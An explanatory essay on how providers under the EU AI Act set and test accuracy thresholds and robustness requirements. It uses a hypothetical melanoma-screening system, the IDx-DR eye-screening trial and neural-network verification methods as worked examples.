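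Under paragraph 6, providers also use tests to find the best protective measures, so a company may run hundreds of tests while it builds a system. Read literally, paragraph 8 requires a threshold for every test. Thresholds matter most for the final acceptance test, which the company uses to decide whether to release the system.

Paragraph 5 requires the provider to judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the residual risk of the whole system. At the standard setting, the mole system misses 20 of the 200 melanomas. Suppose five more go undetected because the photographs are unreadable, and another five because the results are sent to the wrong patient. The company might accept each figure on its own, but together they leave 30 people with an undetected cancer, so the service finds only 85 per cent. In their checklist for recruitment systems, Punzi and colleagues therefore want providers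 to explain why the risk from each hazard is acceptable, and then why the total risk is.

Paragraph 5 also requires providers to reduce risk through design changes as far as "technically feasible", so a provider whose system reaches an acceptable level could still break the law by leaving out an easy improvement.

### A draft standard without a figure

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. CEN-CENELEC state in the scope that the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

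The draft prescribes a process instead. Management is responsible for a policy on how the company sets its criteria. The provider then needs criteria for the residual risk of each hazard and separate criteria for the overall residual risk. It analyses the risks, tests the system according to a written plan, adds protective measures and compares the remaining risk with the criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes it as normal in risk management for a company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and on what basis, before it assesses the risk.

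A written criterion still reflects a value judgement, but it can be objective in the sense that two assessors with the same test results would reach the same verdict. A required sensitivity of "at least 85 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, on no fewer than 200 melanomas confirmed by biopsy" is objective in this sense, whereas "clinically adequate sensitivity" leaves each assessor to decide what is adequate. The choice of 85 per cent can also rest on evidence, such as how quickly missed melanomas spread, and an assessor can check that evidence even if she would have weighed it differently.

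Read alone, this wording would let a company set an objective criterion of 50 per cent. The draft limits this freedom by having providers consider the state of the art when they decide whether a system is fit for the market. But providers still judge their own products, which creates a problem of legitimacy. The wording may also change, since the German public enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's draft closed only on 11 November 2026.

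According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of capability at which they must add particular safeguards. These thresholds set when a developer must act, but not how much harm may remain afterwards.

### Reference points for the threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the acceptance threshold as the gap a developer will tolerate between its model and an ideal one. The size of that gap depends on what the developer compares the model with. At its standard setting, the mole system finds 180 of the 200 melanomas. The table compares the system at this setting with several invented benchmarks.

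| Reference point | Benchmark | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average dermatologist | Finds 164 melanomas (82%) | Yes |
| Best dermatologist tested | Finds 188 (94%) | No |
| Practice being replaced | Family doctors find 120 (60%) | Yes |
| Best available product | Finds 190 (95%) | No |
| Fixed risk ceiling | At most 30 missed per 100,000 people screened | Yes |
| Cost against benefit | One missed melanoma counts as 100 false alarms | Yes, and it beats the cautious setting |
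| As low as reasonably practicable | No further improvement at a proportionate cost | Depends on what improvements cost |

A human benchmark is easy to defend, because patients should not be worse off with software than with a doctor, but it is hard to choose which doctors to compare the software with. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and cites earlier studies in which eye specialists found, on average, 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases. A threshold set at the average specialist's level could therefore have been as low as 33 per cent or as high as 73 per cent, depending on the study. Requiring software to match the best specialist would exclude mediocre software, but it would also deny useful software to patients who never see a specialist.

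The comparison is harder with two measures. Suppose the average dermatologist has a specificity of 97 per cent and the system 95 per cent. The system then finds 16 more melanomas but raises 1,996 more false alarms, about 125 for each extra cancer. Whether it is better than the dermatologist depends on how much weight a missed melanoma is given relative to a false alarm. A second opinion also helps when two dermatologists miss different melanomas, as they often will, whereas two clinics with the same software will make the same mistake on the same photograph. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that one might demand more of software than of people because software's decisions can be harder to contest.

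They suggest looking first at the system's role. In their example, dermatologists at a hospital check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a family doctor to notice a suspicious mole. Software that replaces the yearly checks would have to outperform the dermatologists, while software that only supplements the family doctors could be less accurate. Software used to decide which patients a specialist sees first might be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing procedure.

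Comparing a system with the practice it replaces measures the change that patients actually experience, but it carries over the faults of the old practice. If recruiters used to reject 30 of 100 qualified older applicants, a system that rejects 29 would pass. The old practice may also change once the software arrives, because a patient whom the system has cleared may ignore a mole she would otherwise have shown to a doctor. An entirely new procedure has no earlier practice to compare with, so the provider has to judge the harm directly.

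Using the best available product as the minimum would leave only one lawful product for each task. It would also be stricter than Article 8, which refers only to accepted good practice. A gap between a product and the best one is more useful as a reason to investigate. If a rival finds 95 per cent of melanomas with no more false alarms, the mole company should be able to explain why its own product finds fewer, perhaps because it uses a cheaper camera or was tested on a harder set.

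Unlike the AI Act, EU vehicle law gives a numerical safety level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, to which Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly. It gives an indicative level of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). A thousand vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about two years and nine months to reach ten million hours.

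A ceiling like this is the same for every manufacturer, and nobody can justify exceeding it by citing the product's other benefits. But it gives a company below the ceiling no reason to improve. Whether a system meets the ceiling can also depend on things unrelated to the system's quality. If melanoma were twice as common, the mole system would miss 40 cases per 100,000 people and exceed the ceiling in the table, although it would be no worse at its task.

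Weighing harms against benefits takes more of the consequences into account. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this when it authorised the eye software, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces its decision summary. The FDA reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so later screening gives another chance to find a missed case, and that a false alarm leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The first reason would be much weaker for melanoma, which can spread before the next screening.

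The AI Act's structure partly supports counting benefits. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated because their potential benefits make the remaining risks acceptable. With high-risk systems, though, the benefits and harms often fall on different people. For example, a bank gains from faster credit decisions, but a wrongly rejected borrower is harmed without any benefit.

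The problem is most serious for fundamental rights. *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, Prinzie's post on a standards forum, gives the example of a system that wrongly refuses a student a place on a course. She argues that methods exist for deciding how much risk to health is acceptable but not how much risk to rights, because a system's benefits typically cannot make up for an infringement. That is slightly too absolute, since EU law permits some indirect discrimination if it is a necessary and appropriate way to pursue a legitimate aim. But the test is then whether the employer or school needed to treat people this way, which can't be settled by adding up harms and benefits. The draft standard now has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without applying it.

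### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law takes costs into account but gives them less weight than benefits. A company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when an unsupported part of an underground road gave way. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

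If the automatic colour check for the clinical camera costs €50,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of €20,000, the company can leave it out under the Hand formula. Under ALARP, the company would first have to show that paying two and a half times the expected loss is grossly disproportionate. No fixed ratio defines gross disproportion, but many people would find that cost reasonable when the loss consists of missed cancers.

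The words "technically feasible" in the AI Act appear stricter still. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this test unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and argued for judging risk management by what is reasonable. The final wording addresses only part of this criticism. It excludes what engineers cannot do, but it would always be feasible for the mole company to collect another 10,000 photographs and improve its model slightly.

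A proportionate reading is therefore more plausible than a literal one. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article, proposes adjusting the Act's requirements to how severe and how uncertain each risk is, which comes close to ALARP. A 2007 Court of Justice ruling also supports this reading, but only to a limited extent because it concerned a different law. The Court dismissed the Commission's claim that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in British workplace law breached an EU directive.

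ALARP cannot set a threshold by itself, because the level it requires depends on which improvements are available and what they cost. It works better combined with a minimum. If the mole system replaces visits to a dermatologist, the company could require it to find at least as many melanomas as dermatologists do, with a limit on false alarms. Above that minimum, the company would keep improving the system until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. This fits both parts of Article 9(5), which require the system to be acceptable and the provider to still make reasonable improvements.

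### A good average and a bad condition

A system can beat its benchmark on average and still fail badly in one situation. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no collisions or injuries.

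This problem would have been hard to see in the average. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a construction closure, and the cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the human rate, their overall advantage would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

A company or regulator can usually exclude the condition in which a system performs badly and keep most of the benefit. California restricted driverless cars on freeways, for example, and they continued to run on city streets. There is a serious argument for looking only at the average, because if driverless cars are safer overall, taking them off the road puts passengers back into cars that crash more often, and more people get hurt. But that argument compares using the cars everywhere with not using them at all, and leaves out the option of restricting them only where they perform badly.

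Article 15 doesn't govern Waymo's American taxis, but Article 9(5) would lead to the same separation because it covers each hazard as well as the whole system. Construction closures are a predictable part of driving, so a provider that knew its system mishandled them would have to justify that risk separately, whatever the system's average performance. For the mole system, the equivalent might be photographs of moles under fingernails. These could be too rare to affect overall sensitivity, but the company should still test the system on them separately or tell clinics not to use it for them.

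### The thresholds in the eye-screening trial

The trial by Abràmoff and colleagues shows how a company and a regulator chose and tested thresholds. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography received four hours of training, then took the pictures and submitted them to software called IDx-DR. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images, which three expert readers graded without seeing the software's output.

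The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, of whom 198 had the disease. The software detected it in 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the figures were 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset, so a system that meets a threshold in the laboratory may not meet it in a clinic.

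The FDA's summary gives the trial's performance thresholds as 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The software's results were above both, but the researchers used lower values in the statistical test, which aimed to rule out a true sensitivity below 75 per cent and a true specificity below 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that true sensitivity was above 75 per cent, but not that it was above 85 per cent. The software would have failed if the FDA had required the whole interval to lie above 85 per cent.

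It is also unclear why the figure was 85. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that it reflected regulatory requirements and the number of people they expected to enrol, but they do not derive it from the harm of a missed case. A later product for the same task had to exceed 82 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity, and it scored about 93 and 91, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. The FDA's rule for this type of software requires a confidence interval for every performance measure but sets no minimum score.

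Missing results can decide whether a system passes. In the eye trial, 40 participants had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent. The software rejected the images of another 33 people as too poor to read, and ten of them had the disease. Counting these ten as missed would lower the sensitivity from 87.4 to 83.2 per cent.

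Leaving out patients without a result was defensible because the instructions tell clinics to retest or refer them. It would be much less defensible if clinics sent those patients home. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a January 2026 study, found lower sensitivity and specificity in ordinary use once it included patients with no usable image. A provider should therefore decide before the test how to count unreadable images.

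### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the mole company requires a sensitivity of at least 85 per cent and its system finds 90 of 100 melanomas. The result is above the threshold, but a slightly worse system could have found 90 by luck. To allow for this, the company can calculate a lower confidence bound and require the bound itself to reach 85 per cent. A common method is the Wilson bound:

Lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

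Here p is the share of melanomas found, n is the number of melanomas tested, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound. If the company repeated the test many times, the bound would exceed the true sensitivity in about 5 per cent of the tests.

| Melanomas found | Share found | Lower bound | Result against 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84.0% | Fails |
| 91 of 100 | 91% | 85.2% | Passes |
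| 180 of 200 | 90% | 86.0% | Passes |
| 173 of 198, as in the eye trial | 87.4% | 83.0% | Fails |

With twice as many cases, the same 90 per cent result would pass instead of failing. But to find 200 people with melanoma in the health service's population, the company would have to screen about 100,000 people and establish which of them have the disease. Even then, a system whose true sensitivity is 90 per cent would fail about one time in three, because it must detect at least 179 of the 200 melanomas to pass. To have a nine in ten chance of passing, the company would need about 380 melanomas, which means screening about 190,000 people.

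The eye trial needed far fewer participants because the disease was much more common. Partway through, the researchers also recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, who accounted for 101 of the 198 cases. The mole company could similarly collect confirmed melanomas from hospital records, provided they resembled the melanomas in the screening population.

The Act does not require the lower bound to reach the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat this as part of the provider's choice, because someone has to decide how much of the range of plausible results must be acceptable. Using the observed score puts the risk that chance skews the result on patients, whereas using the bound puts it on the provider, which can reduce it by testing more people. For a serious harm the bound is the better rule, although it is hard on small firms and on systems for rare diseases. A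 provider that cannot collect enough cases could restrict the first release to clinics where a doctor examines every patient, and gather the rest of the evidence there.

Very rare failures need much longer tests. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the rate:

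Upper bound with no failures ≈ 3 / n

A manufacturer therefore needs about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle causes no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. More than 3,400 vehicles would have to drive day and night for a year to reach that total. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles an hour, their 270 million miles took 18 million hours, which would be too few even with no deaths.

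The calculation also assumes that neither the software nor the driving conditions change, which is unrealistic over such a long test. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence before release, such as tests of dangerous situations on a track or in simulation. Guidance on the regulation from the JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, covers driving scenarios, safety targets and acceptance criteria. Scenario tests can reveal failures much sooner than ordinary driving, but converting their results into deaths per hour requires estimating how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

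### Thresholds for subgroups

A test may include too few cases from a small group to show that the system works for that group. Ten of the 200 melanomas in the mole example are on dark skin. Even if the system found all ten, the lower bound would be 78.7 per cent, so the system could not pass an 85 per cent threshold. To pass, the test would need at least 16 such melanomas, and the system would have to find them all. A test on 200 of them would mean screening about two million people.

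The eye trial had the same limitation. The researchers found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian. At the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of them would have had it. Three cases are too few to show whether the software detects the disease as well in Asian patients as in others.

Requiring every group to pass separately also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. Suppose the company tests four groups with 200 melanomas each, and the true sensitivity is 90 per cent in all of them. The system would pass all four tests less than one time in five. The risk of a chance failure grows with the number of groups, which gives the company a reason to examine fewer.

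Ten cases can still be enough to show that something is wrong. If the system finds only four of the ten melanomas on dark skin, the upper confidence bound is about 65 per cent, far below the threshold. A workable rule would stop a release whenever a group's upper bound falls below the threshold. The rule also needs a minimum number of cases, or a company could avoid being stopped by testing almost nobody with dark skin. With only two cases, for example, the system could miss one and the rule would still not stop the release.

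If a group has too few cases to show clearly whether the system meets the threshold, the company should look for more cases outside the screening population, for example through hospitals in other countries. Until it has them, it should not claim that the system meets the threshold for that group.

### Changing the threshold after the results

Article 9(8) requires companies to set thresholds in advance because a company that already knows its score can nearly always find a reason to accept it. The system that found 90 of 100 melanomas failed because the lower bound of its result was 84.0 per cent. The company could lower the threshold to 84, or keep the threshold and reduce the required confidence from 95 to 90 per cent, which raises the bound to 85.5. It could also decide that two of the missed melanomas were too blurred to count. Each change might look reasonable by itself, but the company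 would not have considered any of them if the system had passed.

Adding cases after a failure is a less obvious form of the same problem. If the true sensitivity is exactly 85 per cent, the system will wrongly pass a single test about 5 per cent of the time. If the company may add another 100 melanomas whenever the first 100 fall short, the chance of a wrong pass rises to roughly 8 per cent. Statisticians can correct for this only if the plan specifies beforehand when the company may look at the results.

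The eye trial had strong protections against such changes. A contractor locked the software before the study and kept the results from the company that made it. The researchers completed their analysis plan before running the analysis, and they did not look at interim results. They changed their recruitment during the trial, but the protocol provided for this, and the statistician who made the decision could not see the software's answers. The software also had to pass on both sensitivity and specificity, so the company could not choose the better result afterwards.

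A company may still have good reasons to change a threshold. New research might show that a type of melanoma spreads faster than doctors believed, which would make missing it less acceptable. Article 9 requires regular review of the whole risk management system, and the draft standard includes a process for updating the criteria. The company should record the old threshold, the new one, the reason for the change and who approved it. If the new threshold is lower and the company already knows its system failed the old one, it should test the system again on new patients and report both results.

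## Deciding which disturbances a system must withstand

A system can meet its threshold in an acceptance test and still fail in a busy clinic, where nurses take blurred photographs, the light is poor and servers break down. Robustness concerns failures like these, but Article 15 does not list the disturbances a system must withstand or set a limit on the damage they may do. The recruitment checklist by Punzi and colleagues also leaves the provider to choose and state the numerical threshold that counts as an appropriate level of robustness.

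*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the choice into two questions. The provider must decide which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and against which disturbances ("robustness to what").

### Which aspect of performance must stay stable

Suppose blur makes the mole system flag fewer moles. Its sensitivity falls from 90 to 78 per cent, while specificity rises from 95 to 96 per cent. Of 30,000 people with blurred photographs, 60 have melanoma, and the system now misses 13 of them instead of six. But it gives about 300 fewer false alarms, so its plain accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that blur improves its product. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise warn that the choice of metric changes how robust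 a system appears.

The provider also needs a baseline. Tamponi and colleagues start from a finished system whose performance under normal conditions is known, and measure how much each disturbance lowers that performance. The acceptable drop should be smaller where errors do more harm.

### Which disturbances belong on the list

Tamponi and colleagues derive the relevant disturbances from the use case, the data and the model. The use case includes the setting where people will use the system, so the mole company has to consider hurried nurses, poor lighting and body hair. The type of data determines what form a disturbance can take, such as noise and blur in photographs or typing errors and unusual wording in text. The model matters because two designs can react differently to the same change.

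Two research projects that used similar image models to detect disease tested them very differently. In one, researchers attacked a kidney cancer model with six methods of deliberately altering tissue images, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones. The comparison does not show that either test was sufficient. A provider selling either system would have to consider both kinds of disturbance, because a hospital might buy a new scanner for its kidney samples, and someone might tamper with a chest X-ray.

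The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, describes two ways to list the disturbances. Developers can break the intended environment down into conditions such as weather and lighting, or start from failures in the field and work back to their causes. The draft also distinguishes disturbances inside the intended domain from inputs outside it. For software that recognises German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. Testing the software on Austrian speakers doesn't extend its intended purpose, but it lets users know how the software will perform if they use it with those speakers.

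Disturbances can also occur together. Blur often accompanies dim light, because a camera needs a longer exposure in the dark. With ten disturbances at three strengths each, a provider needs 30 tests to cover each disturbance alone and another 405 to cover every pair. The draft requires tests only on "meaningful combinations", which keeps the work manageable but means the provider also has to justify which combinations it chose.

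### A good average with a failing group

Suppose tests large enough to make chance unimportant show that the mole system's sensitivity is 90 per cent on clear photographs and 78 per cent on blurred ones. Blurred photographs make up 30 per cent of use, so the average is:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 78% = 86.4%

The company has set a floor of 85 per cent. The system passes on average but falls seven points short on blurred photographs, which contain 60 of the 200 melanomas and 13 of the 27 that the system misses. At a clinic where more than about 42 per cent of photographs are blurred, the same software averages below 85 per cent.

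The ISO draft requires developers to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold. This exposes the problem only if the company has set a suitable threshold for blurred photographs, since it could set 75 per cent for them and pass. The draft also requires providers to justify their thresholds, and 75 per cent would be hard to defend because a melanoma is just as dangerous when the photograph is blurred. A lower threshold for blurred photographs would make more sense if a doctor examined everyone whose photograph was unclear.

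A real test might contain too few blurred photographs to show whether the system meets the floor. If the system found 47 of 60 melanomas, the upper confidence bound would be 85.8 per cent, so the true sensitivity might still meet the floor. The company can get more cases by blurring clear photographs of confirmed melanomas. If the system found 156 of 200 such melanomas, the upper bound would be 82.4 per cent, which is below the floor. Each mole would appear in both a clear and a blurred version, so differences between patients could not explain the drop in sensitivity. But artificial blur may not resemble the blur from a shaking hand, so the company should also test real blurred photographs.

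The company might fix the problem without changing the model. Suppose the software detects blur and prompts the nurse to take another photograph, which gives clear pictures of 50 of the 60 melanomas. The system finds 45 of those 50 and about eight of the other ten, which raises sensitivity in the group to 88 per cent. If 25,000 people need a second photograph and each takes a minute, the nurses spend about 417 extra hours to find six more melanomas.

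### What the test methods can prove

| Method | What a good result shows | Systems it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on disturbed data | The system copes with the disturbances tested | Any system the provider can run |
| Worst-case search | The search found no harmful change, but one may exist | Large neural networks |
| Statistical estimate | Failures are rare if the assumed disturbances are realistic | Any size, but rare failures need many runs |
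| Verification tool | No change within the limit alters the answer | Mostly networks much smaller than those in practical use |
| Model with a built-in limit on change | No change within the limit alters the answer | Specially designed networks, some of them very large |
| Majority vote over noisy copies | Very probably, no change within the limit alters the answer | Large networks of almost any design |

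The simplest method is to measure performance on normal data, measure it again on corrupted or unfamiliar data, and compare the drop with a limit set in advance. The company can also check whether individual answers change. If the system flags a mole but clears it after someone rotates the picture by 90 degrees, one of the answers must be wrong, and the company can tell this without knowing the correct diagnosis. These tests work on systems of any size, but they cover only the disturbances that someone thought to include.

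In a worst-case search, the company looks for the small change to a photograph that does the most damage:

Worst-case error = max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph, δ is the change to it, f is the model and y is the correct answer. L measures how wrong the model is, and ε limits the size of the change. Under one common limit, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than ε. If ε is 1/255, each value can move by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A typical search program calculates which tiny changes would increase the error fastest, applies them and repeats this from many starting points.

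Finding a harmful change proves that the system has a weakness, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Suppose the mole system finds 180 of 200 melanomas, and the search can hide 60 of those 180. Worst-case sensitivity is then at most 60 per cent. If a mathematical proof shows that 80 of the other 120 stay detectable under every permitted change, worst-case sensitivity is between 40 and 60 per cent.

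A statistical estimate gives the probability that a random disturbance changes the answer. If 10,000 random disturbances of a photograph cause no failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 such disturbances would cause one. That figure holds only if the company drew the disturbances in realistic proportions. According to the ISO draft, these methods can explore a wide range of inputs and find failures but cannot guarantee that there are none. The draft also covers two mathematical methods, based on how well the data separate into classes and how sharply the model's output curves. It recommends them only for comparing models, so a provider should not use them alone to show that a system is robust enough.

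A formal guarantee covers every permitted change, including those that nobody has tried:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

F is the system's final answer and x′ is the altered photograph. Many verification tools try to prove this by passing the whole range of permitted inputs through the network and calculating limits on the output at each layer. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool divides the range into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

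*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 such tools. The competition networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 138 million. A large network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that a tool can prove much about it. The largest came with 18 properties to check, covering changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and a total time limit of six hours.

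Transformers, the design behind most language models, are particularly hard to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that one benchmark therefore used two very small image transformers, with under 80,000 parameters each. These classified only about 60 per cent of small, undisturbed pictures correctly, so a proof about them gives little information about a product that a clinic would buy. Better tools may come quickly, though. The developers of the tool that finished second in the 2026 competition wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

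Some researchers instead design the model to be easy to prove things about. If a change of size ε can move the model's score by at most K × ε, the answer cannot change within this radius:

Guaranteed radius = distance of the score from the cut-off / K

A model's score can change by at most K times the size of the change to its input. If a melanoma scores 0.6 above the cut-off and K is 2, no change smaller than 0.3 can hide it. For an ordinary network, developers can calculate a safe upper limit for K by multiplying the values for its layers. Ten layers with a value of 2 each give 1,024, so the guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.0006. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the value at 1 in every layer and scales this design to between one and two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. The guarantee depends on the special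 design, so a company cannot simply add it to an existing model.

Randomized smoothing works with almost any model. The company adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, often thousands, and uses the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the system flags at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, the guaranteed radius for a yes-or-no answer is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and p at 95 per cent, the radius is about 0.82. The guarantee is only probabilistic because the company estimates p from a sample, and it applies to the majority answer, not the original model's answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the method as the leading one for certifying robustness, because most formal verification works only on models much smaller than those used in practice.

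None of these guarantees automatically covers blur, which can change many pixels by far more than 1/255. The company would have to describe the blur mathematically, for example by its width, and prove that no width up to a chosen limit changes the answer. Real photographs may still contain kinds of blur that the description leaves out. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations. The ISO draft therefore recommends further checks when a developer moves a network to different hardware.

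For the mole system, tests on real and artificial blur should come first, because blur is the problem patients face. A guarantee against tiny pixel changes would be useful extra evidence, but even with that guarantee the system could still miss 22 per cent of melanomas in blurred photographs.

### Backups, safe failure and feedback loops

Under Article 15(4), providers can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as a spare component that takes over when another fails. A server that is unavailable 1 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If two such servers fail independently, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. But a second copy of the same model does not help with blurred photographs, because both copies make the same mistake.

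Adding a second, different model might help. If each model missed 22 per cent of the melanomas in blurred photographs and their errors were independent, the two together would miss only about 5 per cent. But models trained on similar photographs often fail on the same ones. Flagging everyone whom either model flags also produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5 per cent of people without melanoma, the two together could wrongly flag almost 10 per cent of them.

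A fail-safe plan determines what happens when the system cannot work reliably. Recital 75 of the Act gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when something abnormal happens or the system operates outside set limits. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises providers to alert the responsible people first, and to shut the system down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. Automatic shutdown would suit the mole system if clinics sent patients without a result to a doctor. Stopping an AI-controlled insulin pump could be dangerous, so the safe response might be to switch to a fixed dose and sound an alarm.

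Under the ISO draft, a system can be robust because it hands control to a person, but developers then have to test whether it detects when to do so. The whole arrangement needs testing too, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends causing controlled faults in an environment similar to the real one. The mole company could disconnect a server during a trial clinic and check that no patient's result disappears.

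Article 15(4) also requires measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Nolte and colleagues point out that loops can also arise in systems that learn offline, when developers retrain them periodically. AESIA advises providers to treat periodic retraining as continued learning. This is sensible because a wrong label does the same damage whether it enters the training data overnight or in a yearly update.

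Leaving all cleared moles out of the training data would avoid labelling missed melanomas as harmless, but the model would learn only from the kinds of case it already flags. Re-examining a sample of cleared patients would supply correct labels and also help to measure sensitivity. The ISO draft also requires developers to test an updated network on both old and new data, which would show whether it had improved on blurred photographs but become worse on clear ones.

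### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues separate robustness from cybersecurity by whether the disturbance is intentional. Unintentional disturbances fall under robustness in Article 15(4), and intentional ones under cybersecurity in Article 15(5). If ink from a surgeon's marker beside a mole confuses the system, it is a robustness problem, but the same mark in an identical photograph is a cybersecurity problem if an outsider added it to change the result.

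Many technical writers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks. The ISO draft includes resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies the word in Article 15 to users or third parties who try to bypass a system's safeguards. Nolte and colleagues' distinction between the two fits the structure of the article better, since paragraph 5 covers attacks by unauthorised third parties and lists misleading inputs among the threats. Developers can still use one test for both purposes. For instance, a worst-case search may reveal a weakness that an attacker could exploit and that dirt on a lens could trigger by chance.

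An authorised user who deliberately manipulates the system is harder to classify. Suppose a nurse darkens photographs so that the system flags her patients and they see a doctor sooner. She acts intentionally, but she is not obviously an unauthorised third party. Paragraph 4 probably covers her conduct, because it mentions errors arising from the system's interaction with people.

The distinction affects what a provider has to prove. A provider can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, but under Recital 77 of the AI Act it must still meet the requirements on robustness and accuracy. Even if the mole company can show that its software is secure against attackers, it still has to make sure the software can handle blurred photographs.

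### How much robustness the law demands

Nolte and colleagues interpret the "appropriate level" of robustness in Article 15(1) as the level at which a system is "as resilient as possible" under Article 15(4). This reading resolves the apparent conflict between the two phrases, because Article 15(4) then sets the level that Article 15(1) leaves open. It also makes the duty stricter for robustness than for accuracy.

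On this reading, meeting the company's own minimum of 85 per cent is not enough. Suppose the retake request raises sensitivity on blurred photographs to 88 per cent, and a cheap camera stand would raise it to 90. The company could not refuse to supply the stand merely because it already exceeds its minimum. The duty still has limits, because Article 8 lets providers take the system's purpose and accepted good practice into account. "Possible" therefore most plausibly means what a competent provider could achieve with established methods, without making the system worse at its task, so the company would not have to commission a new type of camera.

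Making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy under normal conditions. Suppose the company retrains its model on blurred photographs. Sensitivity rises from 78 to 86 per cent on those photographs but falls from 90 to 89 per cent on clear ones. If 30 per cent of photographs are blurred, average sensitivity rises from 86.4 to 88.1 per cent, so the system finds three or four more melanomas in the population. At that share, losing one point on clear photographs is worthwhile if the gain on blurred ones exceeds about 2.3 points. If only 1 per cent were blurred, the gain would have to exceed 99 points. For rare disturbances, it is usually better to detect the problem and call a doctor than to retrain the model.

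Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable, and Nolte and colleagues present both sides. It may depend partly on the design. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, made models more accurate but left some of them more vulnerable to attack. Hu and colleagues improved on earlier models of the same kind in both accuracy on normal images and guaranteed robustness. At least part of the earlier trade-off therefore came from the available techniques, although their comparison doesn't show that models with guaranteed robustness match the best ordinary ones.

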